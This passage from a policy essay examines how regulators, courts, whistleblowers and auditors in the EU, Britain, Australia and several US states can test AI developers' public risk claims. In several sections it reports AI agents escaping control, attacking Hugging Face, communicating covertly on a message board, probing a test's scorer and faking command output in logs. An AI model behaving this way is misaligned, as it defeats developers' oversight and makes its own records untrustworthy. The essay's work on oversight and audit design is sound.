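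Risk judgements are easier to challenge under the EU rules than in most of the American cases, because the Commission can challenge the quality of a company's assessment without proving that its conclusion is wrong. If a company tested its model poorly and then called the model's biological risk acceptable, it might have breached its duty to assess the risk even if the model was harmless.

The AI Act would offer no direct remedy if a developer published a misleading system card but gave the AI Office an accurate model report. National authorities could use the EU's general ban on misleading commercial practices against false public statements, but they would have to show that the statements were likely to affect consumers' decisions. Exaggerated warnings also fall mostly outside the AI Act, unless a developer repeats one to the Commission.

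#### A company with $20 billion in turnover

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, it is

$$0.03 \times \$20\text{ billion} = \$600\text{ million}.$$

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of that company's turnover, so California would have to prove 600 violations and win the maximum for each to reach the same total.

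| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the regulator about catastrophic risk | Can lead to a fine | Illegal |
| Misleading the public about it | No specific ban | Illegal |
| Power to demand evidence | Specific powers to obtain documents and test models | None beyond the Attorney General's general powers |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty at $20 billion in turnover | $600 million | $1 million per violation |

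Actual fines may be far below the maximum, because the Commission must consider the breach's seriousness and duration. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Google's parent company takes in several hundred billion dollars a year, so the fines came to well under 1% of turnover. A similar fraction of $20 billion would still exceed SB 53's cap for a single violation.

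The Commission must share its preliminary findings with a developer and let it respond before fining it under the AI Act. The developer can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who works as a representative for AI developers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, a Saturday.

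The requests were confusingly titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about some AI systems (products built on models). But the August requests concerned models, and Article 91 does not give companies the option to decline.

According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two separate sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent testing and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If that is right, the large number mainly reflects a dispute about copyright, and it is not known how many companies had to answer questions about safety. The Commission has not named any of them. Several news reports instead gave the impression that it had questioned more than 30 companies about safety. For example, Boursorama's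 *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the requests to that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The requests followed loss-of-control incidents, but the questions about security and monitoring also matter for misuse, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model will struggle to catch someone planning an attack. Article 55 covers weapons and cyberattacks, and according to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about it.

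On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their "house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention this power in connection with specific incidents. The Commission was also building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself, etailment reported. The Commission already had the power to evaluate models, but it was still preparing part of the equipment.

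The Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies on 11 October, according to Arab48, and had announced no finding of a breach and no fine. A request for information does not mean that a company has done anything wrong. No case has yet tested whether the Commission can prove that a developer's risk judgement was poorly supported.

### What the regulator knows and the public doesn't

The Act requires the AI Office to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information it receives. Signatories publish only a summary of a model report, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published.

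There are good reasons to keep these reports confidential. A full account of how a model failed to design a pathogen could help someone else succeed, and a developer may write more frankly about its doubts if its competitors and customers will not read them. But, as with the confidential summaries in California, an outsider cannot tell whether a published card matches the confidential report.

The AI Office could compare the two documents itself. For a narrower purpose, GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* recommends checking a company's advertisements and model report for important behaviour missing from its description of how the model should act. The same method would work for system cards. But the Code does not oblige the AI Office to make this comparison or to tell the public about a mismatch.

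The confidential report could still matter in an American court, as evidence for a claim that European law does not provide. The Act's confidentiality rules bind the authorities and the people who work for them, but the developer keeps its own copy. A state attorney general investigating a system card could demand that copy, and a judge would probably be reluctant to withhold it altogether when a protective order could keep the dangerous details secret.

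### Britain: testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute, whose tests supported much of Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, is part of a government department and has no statutory power over developers. It cannot fine a company or require it to hand over a model, answer questions or correct a system card.

Voluntary testing has worked better than the institute's weak legal powers might suggest. Developers have given it access to models that the public could not use, partly because its staff have skills the companies value and partly because a good relationship with a government is useful. A company might share less if its lawyers thought that every answer could lead to a penalty. But a developer with something to hide can refuse to take part or limit access. The EU has strong legal powers but much less of a public record of testing models.

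Other British laws cover some false statements. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies for misleading consumers without first going to court. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or $2 billion for the company in the example above, which is more than three times the AI Act's maximum. But the authority would normally have to show that the statement was likely to change an average consumer's decision, such as whether to buy a subscription. As in California, that would be hard to show for a claim about biological weapons.

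Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the government does not have to accept the recommendation. The committee is concerned with human rights in general, so the bill it wants might do little about catastrophic misuse unless the bill also gave someone the power to inspect risk assessments.

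### Australia: questions without a fine

Legislators can also question a developer directly, as Australia's Parliament did with OpenAI at a hearing in October 2026. A hearing can get a company to commit publicly to a specific claim, which critics can later compare with the company's documents. But a committee cannot fine a developer for publishing a misleading system card.

Under Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, a house of the federal Parliament can punish lying to the committee as contempt, with a maximum fine of A$25,000 for a company. The Act also stops people from using what a witness told Parliament to challenge the witness's honesty in an Australian court. An Australian prosecutor who thought OpenAI had misled the public would therefore need to prove it from other statements and records.

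## How does inside information reach regulators and courts?

Prosecutors usually prove that a statement was false by comparing it with the speaker's internal records, so someone first has to get those records out of the company. In the tobacco case, some of the records came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson. He secretly copied thousands of pages, including a memo in which the company's general counsel called nicotine "an addictive drug." Newspapers reported on the documents in 1994, five years before the federal government sued.

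Outsiders can sometimes challenge a developer's statements without inside information. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments and had not done so. Anyone can check whether a document has been published, but a critic needs to see the underlying evidence to show that a published assessment misdescribes it.

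### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and this leads to death or injury;
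- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act follows this list closely. Starting in January 2027, it will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Hochul signed the act, her office said the 72 hours would start when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. A company that investigates slowly could therefore report an incident more than 72 hours after it happened and still meet the deadline.

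California said the attack on Hugging Face fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047 instead.

These triggers are even less useful for learning about misuse. Suppose a developer discovers that a would-be terrorist got past its biological filters and received detailed help for weeks before police arrested him. Because nobody was hurt, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report the episode, although it would be strong evidence against a system card that called the filters effective. A regulator checking claims about safeguards would learn most from near misses like this.

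The public sees very little of what developers do report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the Attorney General and other parts of government. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies. The summary will show roughly how many incidents occurred, but not whether any of them contradicts a particular system card.

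### The dispute over California's subpoena

An investigator can demand records that no reporting rule covers. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says in its later complaint that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK cautions that these incidents were reported by the company and are not confirmed cyberattacks.

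The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state says in its complaint that the company supplied little except public material, including "self-serving blog posts", and some partly redacted messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that nobody knew the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions.

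OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the company says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. It also says it has published reports and notified the affected organisations.

Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can give many briefings while handing over few documents. Bonta's central claim is that OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it. To test that, he would need the monitoring logs and the messages of the people who were supposed to read the logs, not just briefings.

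The gap between 80 and 27 does not prove deception either, because that depends on what OpenAI had led people to think the 27 represented. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and explained how it would decide on future ones. It said that the six did not cover all known cases, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. It also conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A company that calls its list incomplete has not lied by leaving something out, though a regulator could still object if the omitted cases were much worse than the published ones.

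There is some reason to worry about how OpenAI chose what to disclose. Earlier that month, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had made it public. Under the new framework, any employee can flag a case and ask for publication, but OpenAI's technical staff decide whether to publish it.

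All of these incidents involve a loss of control. Bonta could use the same kind of subpoena to demand the results of a biological uplift trial, and a developer could respond with just as little detail.

### What a lawsuit can force out

Bonta can subpoena documents and testimony before suing anyone, but if a company resists, he has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. The two sides may then spend months arguing over how much he is entitled to see. Once he sues, a judge already oversees the case, and each side must answer the other's relevant requests in a process called discovery. In a California court, discovery can start within weeks. Lawyers can question employees under oath, ask the company to admit or deny specific facts, and demand records from other firms. If a party hides evidence, the judge can fine it or treat a disputed fact as proved.

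The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the case against OpenAI could in this way produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". In a case about biological weapons, the sworn interviews might be the most valuable part. A lawyer could ask each person who tested a model whether they agreed with the published conclusion, which could reveal unwritten doubts. Discovery can also reach a company's competitors. In March 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered Anthropic's chief executive to testify in authors' copyright suit against OpenAI (Law360, *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*).

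Discovery can take years, however. The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in late 2023. In July 2026, the newspaper and 16 other media organisations were still accusing OpenAI of withholding evidence, and asked a federal court to penalise it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A model can be launched and become obsolete in less time. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records about Hugging Face, Myrow reports, which lowers the risk that evidence will disappear in the meantime.

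Companies can usually withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, which gives them a reason to involve lawyers in sensitive safety reviews. Judges often order both sides to keep technical secrets confidential, and would surely do so for details of how a model helped with a pathogen. If the parties settle before trial, the public may never see most of the evidence.

Evidence from one case can help in another. During the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations wrote to Bonta about what the trial was revealing and asked him to revisit his agreement to the company's restructuring, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). That dispute was about OpenAI's charitable mission, but if a judge unsealed a safety memo, it would be equally useful to someone challenging a system card.

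OpenAI also used discovery in the Musk case to question its critics, serving subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project says the company wanted to know about every former employee his group had spoken to and what was said (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*). An employee who read this might hesitate before talking to a watchdog, whatever OpenAI's reason for asking.

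### Protection for whistleblowers

Until 2024, OpenAI's departing employees faced a more direct deterrent to speaking out. Vox reported in May of that year that the company had asked them to sign agreements never to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, declined to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. The company also released most former staff from the agreements.

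SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting danger, and from punishing those who do. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. An employee who knew that a system card misstated the results of a weapons test could rely on the second ground without showing that the model was dangerous.

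Under SB 53, the employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform the company's officers and directors at least quarterly.

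An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask the court for an early order stopping it. She has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

But SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who saw a damning memo would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities.

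Contractors get neither protection. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but Wiener dropped them when he narrowed it to reduce opposition. The change brought the section closer to the rest of California's Labor Code, which mainly protects employees, but it leaves out the outside experts AI developers hire to test their models for dangerous abilities. Merrell Williams, the tobacco paralegal, would not have qualified either.

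New York's general whistleblower law covers many individual contractors. In September 2026 the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked people across the AI industry to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. According to Mondaq, the laws she cited include the RAISE Act, a state data-security law and the federal law against computer hacking. The last two are suited to reports about AI agents that break into other people's systems. The RAISE Act was not yet in force in 2026, so a worker who reported a misleading claim about bioweapons that year would have relied more on James's broad power to act against repeated fraud.

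The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of the AI Act that they learned about through work. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel but would probably struggle to enforce those protections against an American employer.

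US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover employees and contractors nationwide and stop companies from using contracts to waive its protections. It does not appear to have become law.

Securities law fills part of the gap for listed companies. Since Anthropic's share sale, federal law has protected its staff when they report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that this protection extends to employees of a listed company's contractors. The SEC can also pay an informant 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. An employee of an outside testing firm who thought Anthropic had misled investors about its biological safeguards might therefore be safer reporting it to the SEC than to California.

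### What insiders may not know or write down

An employee usually sees only part of the evidence. A biologist may know that a model did alarmingly well in a trial without knowing how well the safeguards worked later, while the engineer who built the filters may never see the trial. Either could sincerely report a contradiction that the full record would resolve. Their reports are therefore more useful for helping investigators decide what to request than for proving that a published risk judgement was false.

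The law may also fail to protect someone who reports conduct that is reckless but legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting reports of serious dangers even when no rule has been broken. But it defines catastrophic risk so narrowly that an employee worried about human-directed cyberattacks could be unprotected. Grassley's bill would go further by covering reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI.

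Fear of discovery can also stop people from putting their doubts in writing. In antitrust cases against Google, judges criticised the company for letting employees' chats be deleted automatically when it had a duty to keep them. In one case, the judge told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google. AI companies have similar reasons to discuss awkward results aloud, which leaves no records to preserve if nobody takes notes.

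This caution could backfire under SB 53. A developer that relies on the good-faith exception will find it harder to defend a risk judgement as reasonable without records that its scientists raised objections and that someone answered them.

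## Do independent audits solve the problem?

An independent auditor can see more of a developer's evidence than most of its employees do, and doesn't have to wait for a leak or a lawsuit. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire one every year from 2028. But people use the word "audit" for several different jobs, and a developer can pass an audit of its procedures while publishing a risk judgement that its evidence does not support.

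### What an auditor might check

An auditor might check whether a company followed its own safety framework. If the company promised in the framework to run a bioweapons filter on all traffic, the auditor needs every dated version of the framework, the filter's configuration records and a sample of the traffic it should have screened. She would also want to interview the staff who could switch the filter off. She does not need to use the model or know much biology. An auditor doing this work at Anthropic could have noticed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapons filters while it was still open.

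To repeat a company's tests, an auditor needs the exact version of the model, usually without its safeguards, along with the original questions, prompts and grading rules. She also needs a similar computing budget, or the scores will not be comparable. Repeating a trial with human participants would require new recruits and weeks of work. Re-analysing the raw data from the original trial would take less work and would catch a miscount, but it might not reveal that the company had trained the participants badly.

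To judge whether the company's conclusion is sound, an auditor needs all the results, including unpublished ones, as well as the drafts and the specialists' objections. She also needs experts who can weigh this evidence. For CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, these experts would have to decide whether a model that speeds up an expert team but makes critical errors can substitute for a world-leading specialist, and configuration records and test logs would not be enough to decide that.

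A framework might require only a short biology quiz before release. The company could run the quiz, report the score accurately and announce that its model gives novices no uplift. An auditor checking compliance would find no breach, and a second laboratory could repeat the quiz and get the same score. The announcement would still be unsupported, because a short quiz cannot show what novices could do with the model.

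### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits. The law firm Akerman had pointed out that neither of the earlier laws has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. (California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53.)

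The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, its ban on misleading statements and its good-faith exception. The audits it requires start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later. The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

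Section 10 covers the safety framework and also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who reports on the whole section has to consider whether the company misled the public by understating or overstating the risk. Because of the good-faith exception, she would then ask whether the company had a reasonable basis for its judgement. But the Act does not require her to repeat any test or form her own view of the risk, so a cautious auditor could check only that the company had a careful review process.

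The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of what the company published. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself. The company may make her work on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copy documents. These restrictions are understandable when the documents describe weapons, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend her findings a year later.

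Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General. If the Attorney General asks to see the report, the company can still make the redactions the Act permits. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from its public records law, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps by subpoena. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterward, so an investigator would know that the document existed and who had it.

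### California: optional audits and registered auditors

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813 lets auditors apply for state designation. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they propose to use, and the agency must set procedures for suspending auditors that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. Designating an auditor does not mean the state endorses any model. Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but need not report what it found at any developer.

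The legal effect of such an audit is modest. If someone sues a developer for harm caused by its model, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could show a jury a favourable audit, and the victims could respond that the auditor had looked at the wrong thing. The clause applies to claims of harm, so it may not affect a public prosecutor's suit over a false statement that has not hurt anyone. A more ambitious earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have set up a state commission and allowed for assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

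AB 1405 regulates the auditors' conduct. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies its credentials, a short description of its services and its operating procedure. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence, and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

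In some respects, AB 1405 is stricter about independence than the Illinois Act. Auditors may not assess their own work, negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone who held a relevant post at the client in the previous 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years and describe any material gaps in the access they had. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's own rules on reports and independence instead. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from working for a client for a year after the audit, but the final law doesn't, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

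| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year if it is large | No | No |
| Key date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| State's check on auditors | No advance approval | Designates those that meet its criteria | Registers them and can remove them for misconduct |
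| Can the audited company pay? | Yes, but not according to the result | Yes, but not according to the result | Yes, if the fee is reasonable |
| Who receives the findings? | The company, then the public in redacted form | No rule | The client |

Illinois will therefore require audits a year before California requires auditors to register, and the Illinois Act sets up no register of its own.

### Voluntary schemes

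Developers also promised outside checks in September 2026. Dario Amodei called on companies to let third-party evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its rivals. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could keep up with developers, who release new models every few months. An annual auditor might review a risk judgement about a model that customers no longer use, whereas an evaluator inside the company could read a draft system card and object before the company published it. But someone who works beside a team for months may come to share its assumptions, and if the arrangement is voluntary, a company that dislikes her objections can end it.

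On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that falsely claimed to have an external auditor for catastrophic risk could still be liable under SB 53, which bans misleading statements about how a developer manages that risk.

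News coverage up to early October reported these promises but no findings from an embedded evaluator or from an auditor appointed under the Accord.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has tried to define a good audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers generally and AAL-2, which involves deeper access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The levels measure how far a reader can trust the audit, not how safe the model is, so a dangerous model could receive a very thorough audit. The levels have no legal force, and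 a company could advertise that it had "passed" an audit without mentioning the level.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. The attack was a loss-of-control incident, and the investigators did not assess whether the models could help a human attacker. The case still shows what outsiders can learn with good access, and how much say the company can have in their work.

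The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board on which agents had secretly communicated. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set of records. METR says this substantially deepened its understanding, and it significantly revised the report. An auditor who had to stop after the first visit would have relied on the records OpenAI selected.

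The investigators also tested whether the broader set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could check a biological trial similarly, by picking participants at random from the sign-up sheet and looking for their results in the data the company supplied.

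#### What they could not see

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the part of the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems that took place after 13 July. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The report therefore cannot show whether OpenAI provided the constant oversight that California says it promised.

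The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found several errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

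OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms. In return, METR could say at the top of the report whether anything important was missing. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This arrangement is useful for an audit of weapons risk, where the details may have to stay secret, because readers at least learn whether the omissions matter.

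METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it acknowledged that a wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. But a firm that hopes to be hired again next year will probably feel this pressure more than METR, a nonprofit that charged nothing.

#### What they added

The investigators' findings are hard to separate from what OpenAI would have disclosed anyway. One investigator writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on Planned Obsolescence, that they started a week before OpenAI revealed more about the attack at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's and drew partly on METR's work.

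METR's main contribution was a detailed account of why the agents acted as they did. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and some had received impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. An automated analysis of a sample of 100 agents found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. METR's searches found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

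At least 96 of the records contained output that AI agents had faked to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another, though METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique. Auditors usually worry that a company might alter its records, but anyone who audits a developer's claims about a highly capable model may also have to check that the model has not tampered with the logs.

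METR does not regard this as a full investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, and that this could take weeks or months. Investigating a small uplift trial might be quicker, but it would require biologists or chemists, who could publish less of what they found.

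### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the Act lets a developer hire the same firm every year, or replace one it found too critical. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to call a deviation immaterial, especially since the Attorney General receives a copy of the report and could sue over what it reveals.

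A trial in India measured how much this arrangement can distort reports, and tested a remedy. The state of Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned 473 factories to either the usual system or a reformed one, and followed them for two years.

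Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, but independent teams that measured the same chimneys found that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the legal limit.

The reform changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams re-measured about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

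Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the differences between factories, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reformed one, which suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution. Because the reforms were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

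### Could the same reforms work for AI?

Random assignment and central payment would reduce an AI auditor's dependence on the developer in much the same way. The Illinois Act already requires large developers to pay fees toward the state's cost of administering the law. Those fees do not pay for auditors, but legislators could extend them to do so.

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas there are few large AI developers and few organisations able to examine their models. If only three groups were qualified and two had recently worked for the developer, only one would be eligible, so the choice could not be random. A developer would also have good reason to object if the state sent a randomly chosen firm to examine its weapons-related tests, unless the state had first checked the firm's security.

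The re-checks are harder to copy. They worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney and get a number to compare with the first. If each false reading has an independent one-in-five chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies five readings faces a chance of

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

that somebody will re-measure at least one of them. An AI regulator could use the same method for factual statements and statements of practice. A second team could recount how many harmful requests a model refused, or confirm from the logs that a filter was running on a random set of dates, and an auditor who had approved a false figure would have to explain herself.

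A risk judgement can't be checked with a second reading, as a measurement can, because competent experts can honestly disagree. A regulator that paid auditors for accuracy would have no known correct answer to compare theirs with, and might reward whichever auditor agreed with a second panel of biologists. It could still use several panels to find out how much experts disagree. If five out of ten panels thought a model had crossed the threshold, a confident "no" in the developer's system card would look misleading, even though nobody could prove it wrong.

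The trial's effect on pollution may not carry over to AI either. The regulator in Gujarat had a legal limit to enforce, so an honest report could cost a factory money. No American law sets a maximum level of uplift. An honest audit that found a model more dangerous than its developer had claimed would have consequences only if the developer's own framework required them, the false claim broke the law, or customers and investors reacted.

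### When an audit misleads

Critics of auditing worry that a narrow check will persuade people that a product is safe. This happened with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. The company secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, was approving its quality system. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that such a body had no general duty to examine the implants or make surprise visits, though it had to act on evidence that the implants might not comply with the rules. Patients could easily have taken the certificate to mean that the implants themselves had been inspected.

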